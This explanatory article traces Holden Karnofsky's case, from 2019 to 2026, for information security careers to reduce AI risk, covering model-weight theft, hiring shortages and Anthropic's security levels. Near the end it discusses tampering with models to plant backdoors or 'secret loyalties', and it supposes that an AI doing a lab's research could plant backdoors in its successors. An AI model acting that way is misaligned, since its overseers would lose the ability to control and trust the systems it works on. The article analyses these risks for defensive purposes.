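# Holden Karnofsky's case for information security careers to reduce AI risk, and how it was received

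## The first case for security careers, 2018 to 2021

Information security is the work of protecting information and computer systems from unauthorised access or alteration. Since 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued that people who worry about catastrophes from artificial intelligence should consider a career in it. The argument, which centres on a worry about theft, came from two colleagues, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who had set it out in 2019.

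The most valuable thing to steal from an AI lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) is the file containing a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes many expensive chips and a skilled staff, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having to train it. The lab can watch its own customers for misuse and close their accounts, but it cannot monitor, shut off or recover a copy on someone else's machines.

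Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded. In June 2021, Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would share the post of chief executive with Alexander Berger. Karnofsky continued to oversee the grants on AI and biosecurity, which he and his colleagues grouped under longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credits him with moving the organisation to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster.

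The other organisation involved, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Both it and Open Philanthropy belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, as Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' head of research, said in its August 2021 podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. The people making the early case for security careers therefore belonged to a small circle, and they were also trying to hire.

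### The 2019 post and a failed search

Zabel and Muehlhauser worked on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. Their post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, went up on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 20 June 2019. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) expected states and other attackers to target leading AI projects with growing skill and resources. They wrote of "AI-related intellectual property" rather than model weights, and their phrase would also cover code and research ideas.

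They thought theft would make a malicious or careless group more likely to be the first to deploy a transformative AI system, because the group could steal what it could not build. They also thought theft would worsen races between AI projects, leaving rushed teams less time for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) and for checking that their systems are robust.

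A footnote in the post explains why even a project with a comfortable lead has reason to care about security. A careful lab that is a year ahead of everyone else can spend some of that year on testing, but only if rivals can't steal its system. If they could, every month of testing would be another month in which the theft might happen, and the lab's leaders would be more tempted to skip testing. Ladish and Heim went further in a May 2022 follow-up, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, arguing that if nobody can secure the development of human-level AI, many strategies for alignment are no longer available.

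This argument is based on incentives. Zabel and Muehlhauser described it as a common view among people who had studied the question for several years, though with much disagreement about the details. They cited no theft of an AI system and gave no probability of one.

They wrote that a recruit to a lab's security team could do a lot of good if the recruit was better than whoever would otherwise have taken the job, or understood the particular dangers of AI better. A person's impact shrinks to the extent that someone else would have done the work anyway, a problem known as replaceability. They answered that people who already cared about catastrophic risk would concentrate more on defending against attacks by states, know the strategic questions around AI, and put up with the drawbacks of odd jobs at small organisations. Such a person might also have a good influence on the lab more generally,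 by adding to the demand for work on accidents as well as misuse.

Some of the jobs they had in mind were in research. They reported that some researchers believed alignment work needs a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could be broken or abused. Others wanted to study whether AI would automate hacking, or defence against it, before it did anything else of comparable size. Cryptography could also be useful if rival labs or states ever agree to limits on AI, because each will want evidence that the others are complying. Techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs (which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else) might show how a lab is using its computers without exposing its secrets.

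The post gave biosecurity nearly as much prominence as AI. Someone studying how to counter a pathogen may write down weaknesses in existing defences so they can be fixed, but the same notes would help an attacker. Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that some states were running bioweapons programmes, and states were also the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks. Worry about leaks was already hampering Open Philanthropy's study of biological risk.

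Their best evidence of a shortage was their own experience. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began a preliminary search for a full-time security expert who would work out which protective measures were feasible, help grantees adopt them, and build a field of people doing the same. Sixteen months later it had found nobody. Senior security professionals kept telling them that it was a "seller's market", in which talented experts could choose among jobs that involved running large teams on interesting problems, with pay in six or seven figures.

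The remaining reasons have more to do with Open Philanthropy than with the market. The job matched no familiar title and carried little prestige in the security profession. Staff knew too little about the field to judge candidates well. They were nervous about letting a stranger learn every weak point in their grantees' systems, and they feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with whomever their funder hired. So the search shows that Open Philanthropy struggled to fill an unusual post, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI lab, with a recognisable job to offer and a technology company's salaries, would struggle too.

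In the comments, a reader who had hired security consultants a couple of times, at $200 an hour or more, said it had been no harder than hiring usually is and asked whether Open Philanthropy really found it hard to get ordinary security staff. The authors replied that they wanted something closer to a security officer, who could think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including targeted attacks by states, develop partly custom defences, weigh those against the inconvenience to users, and train the users. They said they had tried a few consultants, who had not met the need so far. In another reply, they added that experienced experts had not readily adapted standard security thinking to these threats.

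In the post, Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended security careers despite expecting few jobs. They put demand in 2019 at roughly 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that the figure would pass 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would pass 75, if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified sharply. A commenter asked what people had said against the career, and the reply was that there might be few such jobs in the next couple of decades, probably fewer than equally valuable ones in AI policy. The argument for the career was that the supply of suitable people was smaller still, because few people focused on catastrophic risk at all and few of those would suit security work.

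Zabel and Muehlhauser thought the path looked most promising for people who already had a technical background, could retrain fairly quickly, and would be content in the profession even if they never worked on catastrophic risk. Discretion and comfort with keeping secrets for years also mattered. They expected the training to be very challenging, did not know how many of those who tried would succeed, and called themselves "especially wary of making strong recommendations". They wrote that nobody should switch without accepting the risk of finding no relevant job within a couple of years, though the profession was well paid.

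Their best guess for training was a top industry team, at Google or another large technology company, "or maybe" a government agency such as the NSA or GCHQ, the American and British signals intelligence services. One commenter doubted that junior government posts would offer good mentors or much freedom to choose problems. The reply was that this was roughly the reason for the "maybe", but that a security clearance might give access to classified knowledge about repelling state-backed attackers. Another reader suggested defence contractors, which do the same kind of work for better pay.

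One reader at Google reported that the post had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer, which was due to start the following Tuesday. Another reader doubted that people become good at security just by choosing it as a career, and wanted to win over established professionals as well. 80,000 Hours collected the names of interested people through an online form and was considering doing its own research. Almost four years later, its article *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) still listed the post as further reading.

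### Karnofsky's aptitudes

Karnofsky's own first contribution was a few paragraphs in a much longer piece, *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky 2021), published on 4 June 2021. The piece as a whole proposed that people early in their careers should think less about paths and more about aptitudes. A path leads to a particular role on a particular problem. An aptitude, in his sense, is a cluster of skills, such as managing people and projects or explaining ideas to a new audience, that someone can build in many jobs and later apply to important problems.

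His reason was that people can learn early whether they are good at something but can seldom predict where they will end up. In the August interview he described two project managers. One hopes to work for an effective altruist organisation some day. The other plans only to get good at project management and find out whether it suits them. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations don't need project managers, but a job nobody foresaw, perhaps at an AI lab, requires much the same skills. Karnofsky thought the second person had been right to ask whether the work suited them.

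Information security is one of nine aptitudes in the post, and it fits the scheme badly. Karnofsky himself said there was little difference in this case between an aptitude and a path, and Wiblin said in the interview that it was getting close to being a career. The entry names two kinds of work and does not mention government. One is research on what attacks are possible and how to defend against them. The other is work inside a company, which involves deciding what it needs to protect, finding practical solutions, and rolling them out and supporting them.

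Karnofsky gave his reasons by quoting the 2019 post, adding that he "broadly" agreed. He quoted passages on the importance of security expertise for AI and biosecurity, the forecast of dozens of jobs within ten years, and the lucrative fallback. He left out the argument about theft and races, the failed search, and the warning about how hard the training would be. The other eight entries describe people or jobs that fit under "Examples", but in the security entry he wrote that, as far as he knew, not many effective altruists had advanced careers in security.

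Karnofsky wrote that security work at any company, or research in any field of security, would do, but he guessed that the best jobs were at Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Facebook and especially Google. Readers were to judge their progress by the same test as managers and office staff, which was whether they were winning raises, promotions and the enthusiasm of impressive colleagues. The entry includes no measure of skill against state-backed attackers, although that threat had made the job special in 2019.

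Karnofsky's general rules elsewhere in the post weaken the recommendation considerably. He declined to rank the aptitudes by impact because any ranking would be a "pretty wild" guess. He thought "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them", so an outstanding communicator will probably do far more good than a mediocre security engineer, however scarce security engineers are. He told readers to prefer the aptitude in which the fewest people are more in demand than they are, or, more simply, to do what they will succeed at. He also asked them to take their own feelings about the work seriously, and ended by discouraging anyone from making a radically different decision because of his advice.

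It is unclear how the rule about demand applies to security, because Karnofsky did not say whether he was comparing a newcomer with the whole profession or only with people who would accept a strange job at a small organisation worried about AI. A newcomer is behind a very large number of people in the profession, but might have been ahead of most of the smaller group in 2021. The 2019 post had relied on the narrower comparison. Whether Karnofsky's rule supports or undercuts the advice to retrain depends on which comparison he meant.

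Karnofsky also thought someone successful in an unrelated job could be very useful if they stayed ready to leave it, with the savings and state of mind to take a large pay cut when an important opening appeared. In the interview he said such a person had a higher expected impact than someone struggling to keep a fashionable effective altruist job. An experienced security engineer at a technology company would fit this description, though Karnofsky did not say so.

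Readers argued about the framework and said very little about security. In the comments under *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, a reader called Linch questioned the weight Karnofsky placed on conventional success. Linch's impression was that, among longtermist acquaintances, more than 60% of those with doctorates from top programmes regretted finishing them, as did more than 80% of those with medical degrees. Linch also thought that much exceptional work came from short, intense efforts in new areas where nobody had a decade's head start, such as early cryptocurrency trading or amateur forecasting during the pandemic.

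Karnofsky answered that he had meant signs such as promotions and good working relationships, which show early on whether a person fits the work, rather than credentials. He was sceptical of advanced degrees by default. He granted that people can rise fast in a neglected new field, but he expected that when AI reached its critical period, many of the best opportunities would go to people who had spent years preparing. His examples were senior people in AI labs and government, those able to run large projects, those with big audiences or networks, those with long experience of large AI models, and those with a deep understanding of the main risks. He did not list security specialists, which suggests that security had a modest place in his thinking in mid-2021.

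One reader judged the post more harshly about six months after first seeing it. They thought it had probably done their plans more harm than good, because it left them thinking they could "sorta continue life as normal" while working a little harder on a few general skills. They would rather have started from what needs to happen in the world and then learned whatever that required. They accepted that the safer approach was probably right for many people, but thought anyone should be suspicious of advice that endorses what they already planned to do.

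Karnofsky had said something similar about his own practice in the August interview. When people called him for career advice, he asked what they had enjoyed and done well, and he often ended by giving them permission to do what they already wanted to do. He thought that was usually the right outcome. But this approach was unlikely to move many people into information security, where he knew of hardly any effective altruists with advanced careers.

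## The stronger case of 2023

By February 2023 Karnofsky was recommending security much more forcefully. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he listed eight kinds of work for people who think AI could determine how this century turns out. Information security came second, after research and engineering on AI safety. He now made the case himself instead of mostly quoting Zabel and Muehlhauser, as he had in 2021, and he began with theft, which he had left out before.

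Karnofsky disclosed in a footnote that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held shares in both. Labs gain from any advice that sends them more applicants, so his claim that they had trouble hiring would ideally have independent support.

### The argument in the Cold Takes post

Karnofsky saw a big risk that hackers or spies would steal a powerful AI system, and he thought this could worsen "just about every kind of risk". Elsewhere in the post he described several of those risks. AI systems might develop aims of their own and take control from humans, one country might gain enormous power over the others, or dangerous capabilities might spread before anyone could assess them. He did not link theft to each of these in turn, but it could worsen all three. A thief may check a system's aims less carefully than its developer would. The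 thief may also be a government that few people would trust with so much power, and every theft leaves one more group with a copy. Karnofsky also repeated the 2019 point that theft deprives careful developers of the time they need for alignment research.

Karnofsky then argued that AI might be unusually hard to protect. An AI system is "fundamentally just software", unlike uranium, which a thief has to carry away. Yet it could become valuable enough for well-funded state programmes to go "all-out" to steal it, and a single breach could be catastrophic worldwide. Few companies plan for that combination. Karnofsky thought labs might need measures "well beyond what one would normally aim for in a commercial context", and wanted people to start experimenting with them early. In a later report on protecting model weights, RAND, an American research institute, also called for large investments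 to start at once in case AI advances quickly.

Karnofsky said that, from what he had seen, the labs had "a lot of trouble finding good security hires". He attributed much of this to demand exceeding supply throughout the profession, and said that people who could balance security against practical needs were especially scarce. He disagreed with the idea that labs could solve their main security problems just by recruiting from the existing industry. He gave no figures for vacancies, salaries or the time it took to fill a post.

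He also thought security was an easier path than alignment, because a newcomer can learn from a large community of people who protect things other than AI. He wrote that the role requires either security expertise or the willingness and ability to start in a junior job, probably outside AI. More generally, he advised readers to stay out of AI-related work for a while and build skills rather than rush into a job that suits them only moderately well. Future security specialists give up less than most people by following this advice, since the junior jobs in their field are mostly outside AI anyway.

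In his boldest claim, Karnofsky wrote that it was "plausible to me that security is as important as alignment right now", judged by how much one more good person would help. This could be true even if the two problems were not equally serious, because an extra person can help a great deal on a smaller problem if hardly anyone is working on it. He made the claim tentatively, calling it plausible rather than likely, limiting it to the present, and not estimating how much an extra person would help in either field. Five months later he still regarded misaligned AI as the biggest single risk.

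The security entry in the Cold Takes post recommends jobs at major AI companies and research into new techniques. In a separate entry on government policy, Karnofsky encouraged people to advise governments, especially the US government, on how to think about AI, and to find out what other countries were building. He did not mention jobs protecting government systems.

### Can a mature field be a neglected career?

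Karnofsky described security as a mature field with plenty of mentors, but also as a badly neglected career for people worried about AI, and he noted that these claims seemed to conflict. He answered in a footnote that plenty of people are good at security, but most of them do not work on AI, and employers outside AI need a huge number of them. He expected more of them to move to AI if it became extraordinarily capable, but feared this would be too late because preparing for the problems might take many years.

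This resolves the contradiction, because a profession can have thousands of teachers and still have very few people working on one particular problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 192,900 information security analyst jobs in the United States in 2025 (*Information Security Analysts*). According to a talk given after Karnofsky's post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's whole security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people.

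But if so many capable people already exist, the quickest way to staff a lab is to persuade some of them to move. A shortage across the profession explains why that is expensive, but not why a beginner would be a better choice. Someone who spends several years learning the trade adds one person to a market where every employer is competing, and a lab benefits only if that person then chooses to work there. The advice therefore relies heavily on newcomers' commitment to reducing AI risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser had argued directly for the value of that commitment. Karnofsky barely mentions it in his security entry, though he returned to it in July.

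His point about mentors is also in some tension with his point about the special difficulty of AI. The more a lab's problem differs from ordinary commercial security, the less a newcomer can learn about it from people who work in commercial security. The newcomer would still learn the basics, which may be much of the job. In July Karnofsky said that a lot of the work was getting companies to do things that everyone already knows they should do, but that take a great deal of effort in practice.

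### One part of a four-part strategy

He made that remark in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published on 31 July as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. The interview covered a four-part "playbook": alignment research, information security, standards and monitoring, and a lab that manages to be both successful and careful. Standards and monitoring meant tests for dangerous AI, with rules to stop labs from training or deploying systems that fail.

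Karnofsky pointed out that a thief could train a stolen model further and remove whatever the developer had done to make it behave well, so even excellent alignment work would give little protection against a stolen copy. He said he had thought about many ways the future could go well, and in almost all of them nobody evil steals the weights. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours put this part of the interview first in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025).

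Karnofsky argued that security is useful even if it can't stop every attack. Better defences might leave a state able to steal a system but force it to spend more money, take a greater risk of being discovered, and need months longer. He thought a few months could matter enormously once AI systems were doing research at great speed, and the lab might have a better system by the time the thief succeeded. This matters for the career advice because one more competent engineer would make very little difference if security were worthless until it could stop every state.

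Wiblin, who said he basically agreed, tried to argue the other side. Even if an enormous effort raised the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, he argued, a government could easily pay that, so perhaps labs should not train such models at all, or should move the training inside the NSA. Karnofsky replied that refusing to train works only if everyone agrees to it forever. If the NSA can be secure, he said, a company probably can be too, with enough effort and enough security people to work out what the NSA does differently. He also said that a billion-dollar theft would not be easy for a state just because it could afford one. Difficult operations go wrong, and a country that risks being caught and punished is in a different position from one that can steal unnoticed.

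Wiblin also suggested that partial security might give labs false comfort. Karnofsky thought the opposite was more likely, since a large team of experts would tell the lab plainly that its system was not safe. That depends on the lab's leaders listening to them. His argument about delay also lacks evidence on how long better defences would delay a determined state. He said only that he doubted a state could steal any system, however well secured, in a week without being caught.

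The objection he heard most often was that AI companies should just hire the best people from the existing security industry. He answered that hiring in security is a "nightmare". When Open Philanthropy was looking for a security specialist, he asked a professional to watch out for candidates. The professional laughed at him and said that all the good people had exciting, well-paid jobs in which they barely had to work. Like the failed search in the 2019 post, this story is weak evidence about hiring at labs.

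His other answer was stronger. He accepted that labs might eventually be able to hire the best people in the field, but said that a company cannot "bolt on" security overnight, because its culture, habits and operations have to develop over years. That is a good reason to hire early, but it applies equally to an experienced engineer from a bank and to a newcomer who cares about AI risk. Karnofsky added that people who cared about these issues would be valuable in the work and might gain influence at the lab.

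Karnofsky thought the effective altruism community had "kind of screwed up" by not emphasising security more. He imagined a world in which the community had spent ten years raising the alarm about stolen AI systems and had only a few people working on alignment. He wasn't sure whether that world would be better than the real one, but he thought a more balanced one probably would be. He warned that he was no expert, and that "security" covers many jobs, including research, engineering and management.

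In the interview, Karnofsky discussed government as a regulator rather than an employer of security staff. He liked the idea of requiring a licence for very large training runs, and if the licence had only one condition, he would want it to be a minimum standard of information security. He said governments should arguably treat all AI models as top-secret information, with networks cut off from the internet and other painful restrictions.

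### Bloomfield's career review

Karnofsky's February post referred readers to the 2019 post and a recent 80,000 Hours report for practical detail. The report was almost certainly Jarrah Bloomfield's career review, *Information security in high-impact areas*, which 80,000 Hours first published on 18 December 2022. A copy has been on the Effective Altruism Forum since 16 January 2023.

The review covers much more than AI. It opens with Russian intelligence hackers' theft of about 60,000 emails from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Podesta had received a fake warning about his password, and an aide who meant to call it "illegitimate" typed "legitimate" by mistake. Bloomfield also had in mind laboratories with dangerous genetic sequences, grantmakers with confidential files, and nonprofits that criminals might defraud or blackmail.

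Most of the work Bloomfield described is defensive and fairly ordinary. A security specialist checks how the organisation has set up its laptops, accounts and cloud services, looks for weaknesses, and advises colleagues on working safely. At a small nonprofit, one person may do all of this. Security measures usually make other people's jobs more awkward, so explaining the reasons for them well can matter as much as technical knowledge. Jobs that involve breaking into systems to test them exist mainly at very large organisations and at consultancies, where staff often have little choice of client.

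Bloomfield thought someone who understood an organisation's cause could do much more good than another hire, because standard security advice is geared towards profit and regulation. A reader asked in the comments why such organisations could not simply explain their needs to ordinary professionals.

The review says the main ways into the field are to take a computing degree, preferably with a part-time IT job or an internship, or to start on an IT help desk or in a junior software job and move across, as many professionals have. Certificates can help but are not essential. Bloomfield suggested trying the work first through free hacking exercises, university competitions, or a home-built web server to attack and defend. The review advises spending the first few years somewhere with good security and experienced colleagues, such as a technology company, a financial firm or a security consultancy.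 Small organisations with important missions often cannot train beginners. By 2026, in *AI security*, 80,000 Hours was recommending the work mainly to people who already had security experience.

Bloomfield warned that a security job can achieve very little. Many organisations have a security team mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and rules applied without care for the results lead to "security theatre". Bloomfield wrote that it is "not uncommon" for professionals to find they are barely making their employer safer. This matters when choosing between labs, because how much good a security engineer does depends on whether managers will accept slower work and higher costs.

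The review also argues that security may carry less risk of doing harm than other technology jobs. Attacks on a company often harm outsiders, such as people who trusted it with their private information, so preventing attacks can help even if the company itself does little good. Karnofsky had made a similar distinction in February, when he described joining a lab as debatable if the role was not focused on safety or security. The argument is convincing for customer records but weaker for model weights. Keeping weights from thieves protects the public, but it also protects the lab's lead, which benefits a reckless lab as much as a careful one.

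Bloomfield was undecided about government work. Governments hold weapons designs and diplomatic secrets whose theft could destabilise relations between countries, so protecting them could be very valuable. Setting and enforcing sensible security policy could also have far-reaching effects because governments are so large. But established bureaucracies resist change, and a good employee may accomplish little. Bloomfield thought jobs at national security agencies or their contractors could do good directly and provide experience and contacts for later policy work. Bloomfield advised people in these jobs to check regularly whether the work was making a real difference and to consider leaving if it wasn't.

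### Why 80,000 Hours made it a priority

80,000 Hours added information security to its priority paths in April 2023, placing the field among the highest-impact careers it had researched. It had also updated Bloomfield's review. An audio version from June has a section on the security of advanced AI systems that the January text lacks, so AI had probably become more prominent in the case for the career.

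The main reason was the 2019 argument about theft and races, which anyone can assess without inside knowledge of the labs. 80,000 Hours also thought that the career was underrated and that each talented recruit could therefore add a lot.

The evidence of a shortage at the labs was much thinner. 80,000 Hours had talked to "a lot of people in key organisations, particularly AI labs", who often said that security roles were very important but hard to fill, and many of these organisations wanted recruits who cared about doing good and preventing catastrophe. It did not say how many people it had asked, which labs they worked for, or how long the jobs had been open. The labs were in a good position to know whether the roles were hard to fill, but almost any employer would like more applicants. Karnofsky's account also came from contact with AI companies, so it may not be independent of 80,000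 Hours' account.

The one labour-market figure was a US government projection that jobs for information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 21% growth from 2025 to 2035, still far above the 3% for all occupations. Both figures cover the whole economy, including the many analysts who run firewalls and write recovery plans for ordinary companies. They don't measure whether labs can find people able to resist state-backed attackers. Rapid growth elsewhere could make hiring harder for the labs, because other employers would be competing for the same people.

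The figures are better evidence that the career offers a well-paid fallback, which both 80,000 Hours and the 2019 post counted in its favour. Median pay for American analysts was $129,180 in 2025. But the bureau also reports that analysts typically need a bachelor's degree and related work experience, so a newcomer needs several years of preparation before the fallback is worth much. 80,000 Hours told readers that they needed at least some technical knack and should stay out of the field if they would not be happy doing the work.

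## Security hiring at the labs and Karnofsky's revised view, 2023 to 2026

In May 2024, Anthropic reported in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that around 8% of its employees worked on "security-adjacent areas", and that it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimated that protecting its models from criminals and most other attackers would take roughly 5–10% of employees.

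Anthropic was therefore already within its own range in 2024. Keeping the share at 8% would still require a lot of hiring as the company grew, from 40 people at a staff of 500 to 240 at a staff of 3,000. Neither document gives a headcount, and "security-adjacent" may include people who are not security specialists.

Much of Anthropic's security work in 2024 concerned its own staff. The company thought the greatest danger to its weights was an attacker taking over an employee's computer. Its security team was introducing rules that let employees access the weights only for a limited time and with a colleague's approval. Anthropic expected this to change every part of the working day, so the team spent a lot of time with researchers, trying not to slow them down. This fits Karnofsky's 2023 claim that labs need people who can balance security against practical needs. Anthropic (2026) also records,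 in its log of changes to the policy, an October 2024 plan for an in-house team with expertise in persistent attackers, insider threats, incident response and secure design.

Karnofsky's next list of job openings, *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (January 2024), included alignment research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with jobs running their safety policies. The only security jobs it named were "cybersecurity roles" at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Recommending government jobs of this kind was new for Karnofsky, but he did not specify whether they involved protecting the institute or testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. He was looking for organisations with at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board and for jobs that suited people new to AI risk, so leaving out security jobs at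 the labs doesn't show that he had lost interest in them.

The post gives a new reason to expect more security jobs. Karnofsky hoped that companies and governments would test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and demand protective measures for systems that had them. Security would then be a condition of releasing a powerful model, so companies would have to make it a priority.

### What created the jobs

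In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop and promote the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy, a company's published statement of the safety and security measures its models require. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with "more aggressive capacity building for security".

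He is not a neutral judge of this, because he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy and is married to the company's president. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview published in October 2025, describes his financial stake in the company as big. That stake has since grown; Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, puts Anthropic's value at about $2 trillion on its stock market debut in November 2026.

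Anthropic would have needed many of these people anyway. It had commercial secrets to protect, it had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and in 2024 it planned regular checks that its security complied with its contracts, the law and its own policy. Career advice may have changed who applied for the jobs, but it could hardly have created them, and Anthropic does not mention where the recruits came from in its accounts of its security programme. The growth in security staff is therefore not evidence that the advice worked, and Karnofsky's clearest influence on hiring came through Anthropic's policy.

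### How the policy linked capabilities to security

Until February 2026 the policy worked by conditions. Anthropic tested its models for a few dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. If a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that it was safely below, the model needed a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), which is a set of protections against misuse and theft. Version 2.2 set these security requirements:

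| What the model could do | Security required | Attackers it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | Most attackers without a state's resources |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | Most attackers without a state's resources |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 (expected) | State-level attackers |
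| Dramatically speed up AI progress | ASL-4 or higher | State-level attackers |

If ASL-3 security was not ready in time, Anthropic was to use temporary measures that were just as strong. If it could not do that, it was to delete the weights. It also promised not to train any model as capable until the security was in place. In theory, inadequate security could have stopped the company's main business, although Anthropic was free to revise the policy.

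Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack widely without picking a target. It did not cover attacks by state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic or by about ten other groups with similar resources.

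That same month Anthropic narrowed the standard further. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded any insider who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because its models would not yet add much to their ability to do harm. But the standard it put into practice did not cover the targeted state attacks that had worried Zabel and Muehlhauser in 2019.

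ASL-4 was supposed to deal with them, but Anthropic never defined it in detail. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, it gave the difficulty of the higher levels as one reason for the rewrite and cited RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. RAND's highest level, Security Level 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called this "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from the national security community.

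The finding covers only the strongest states when they are trying their hardest, and it leaves open how well a company could resist a lesser effort. It was also two years old when Anthropic quoted it. But according to a summary of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most labs were only at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

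Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry have security roughly at RAND's level 4 once AI can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. Anthropic makes less definite commitments for itself. It will fund "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats, including those from its own staff and models. It had started the moonshot projects by April 2026.

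Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its security falls short. It argues that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

A security team could now find it harder to get time or money, because it can no longer point to a rule under which training must stop. Karnofsky doubts that much has been lost. In his experience, the old policy mostly worked because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who got in the way met resistance. He thinks specific and achievable goals may work better, but he calls this an open question.

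### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

In his February 2026 post, Karnofsky took responsibility for having emphasised the security of model weights. He still thinks it is "extremely important", but he has "a better sense today of just how difficult" it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers, and he no longer finds it obvious that this should be the top security priority.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the thresholds for ASL-4 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to withstand state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that it would have much the same effect. In 2023 he had told Wiblin that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can be too. But in 2026 he wrote that he had never expected protection against states to be achievable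 if transformative AI came very soon. He had promoted it as a goal anyway, assuming that companies would push back on what they couldn't do and that people would "figure something out".

Anthropic had put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a very large file, such as a model's weights, slow to steal. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he also worried that the focus on weights had led Anthropic to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack.

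He had given another reason in the October 2025 interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded that July. He distinguished confidentiality (keeping attackers from getting sensitive information) from integrity (keeping them from tampering with or disabling a system). An attacker who tampers with a model might plant a backdoor, which is a hidden way to control it, or a "secret loyalty" that makes it serve someone other than its owner.

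Karnofsky imagined ten companies with equally capable models. He argued that if one or even three of them became impossible to steal from, the world would be hardly any safer, because a state would steal from one of the others. But if attackers had sabotaged seven of the ten, it would be very good to have three that still worked as intended. He also pointed out that protecting integrity guards against AI systems as well as people, since an AI that does much of a lab's research might be able to plant backdoors in its successors. He said that he was not a security expert, and that many security measures protect both confidentiality and integrity.

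Wiblin mentioned an argument that vulnerability to sabotage could be useful, because the United States and China might hold back from an arms race if each feared that the other had tampered with its models. Karnofsky thought it just as possible that both would go ahead anyway, each afraid that the other would take the risk.

Many critics of the February post were angrier about the end of the promise to pause than about security. One said that people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. Another critic, whose comment a reader reposted under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused him of shirking responsibility on government regulation. Others complained that the discussion had ignored his financial interest.

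The most damaging criticism of the security goals came from someone who had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that no company could protect itself from state-backed hackers without drastic measures. The critic said nearly all of them dismissed the warning. The critic thought this had led to bad strategy, because people who wanted to beat China to powerful AI had assumed that China could not steal it, and some of them might have chosen differently if they had known how unlikely companies were to prevent the theft.

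That is one person's account of private conversations, but Karnofsky now agrees with the technical judgement behind it, at least for the next few years. This matters for his career advice because anyone who started training in 2023 to keep weights away from states was preparing for a task that he no longer thinks a leading lab can complete in that time without slowing down drastically.

### What one more security hire is worth

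Karnofsky's ten-company argument changes considerably when the threat is sabotage rather than theft, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose each company independently has an even chance of losing its weights to a state this year. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 1,000, and making one company perfectly secure raises it only to about 1 in 500. If each company instead has an even chance of being sabotaged, making one perfectly secure raises the expected number of unsabotaged companies from 5 to 5.5 and guarantees at least one. The difference doesn't depend much on the exact probabilities, as long as theft is fairly likely at most of the companies.

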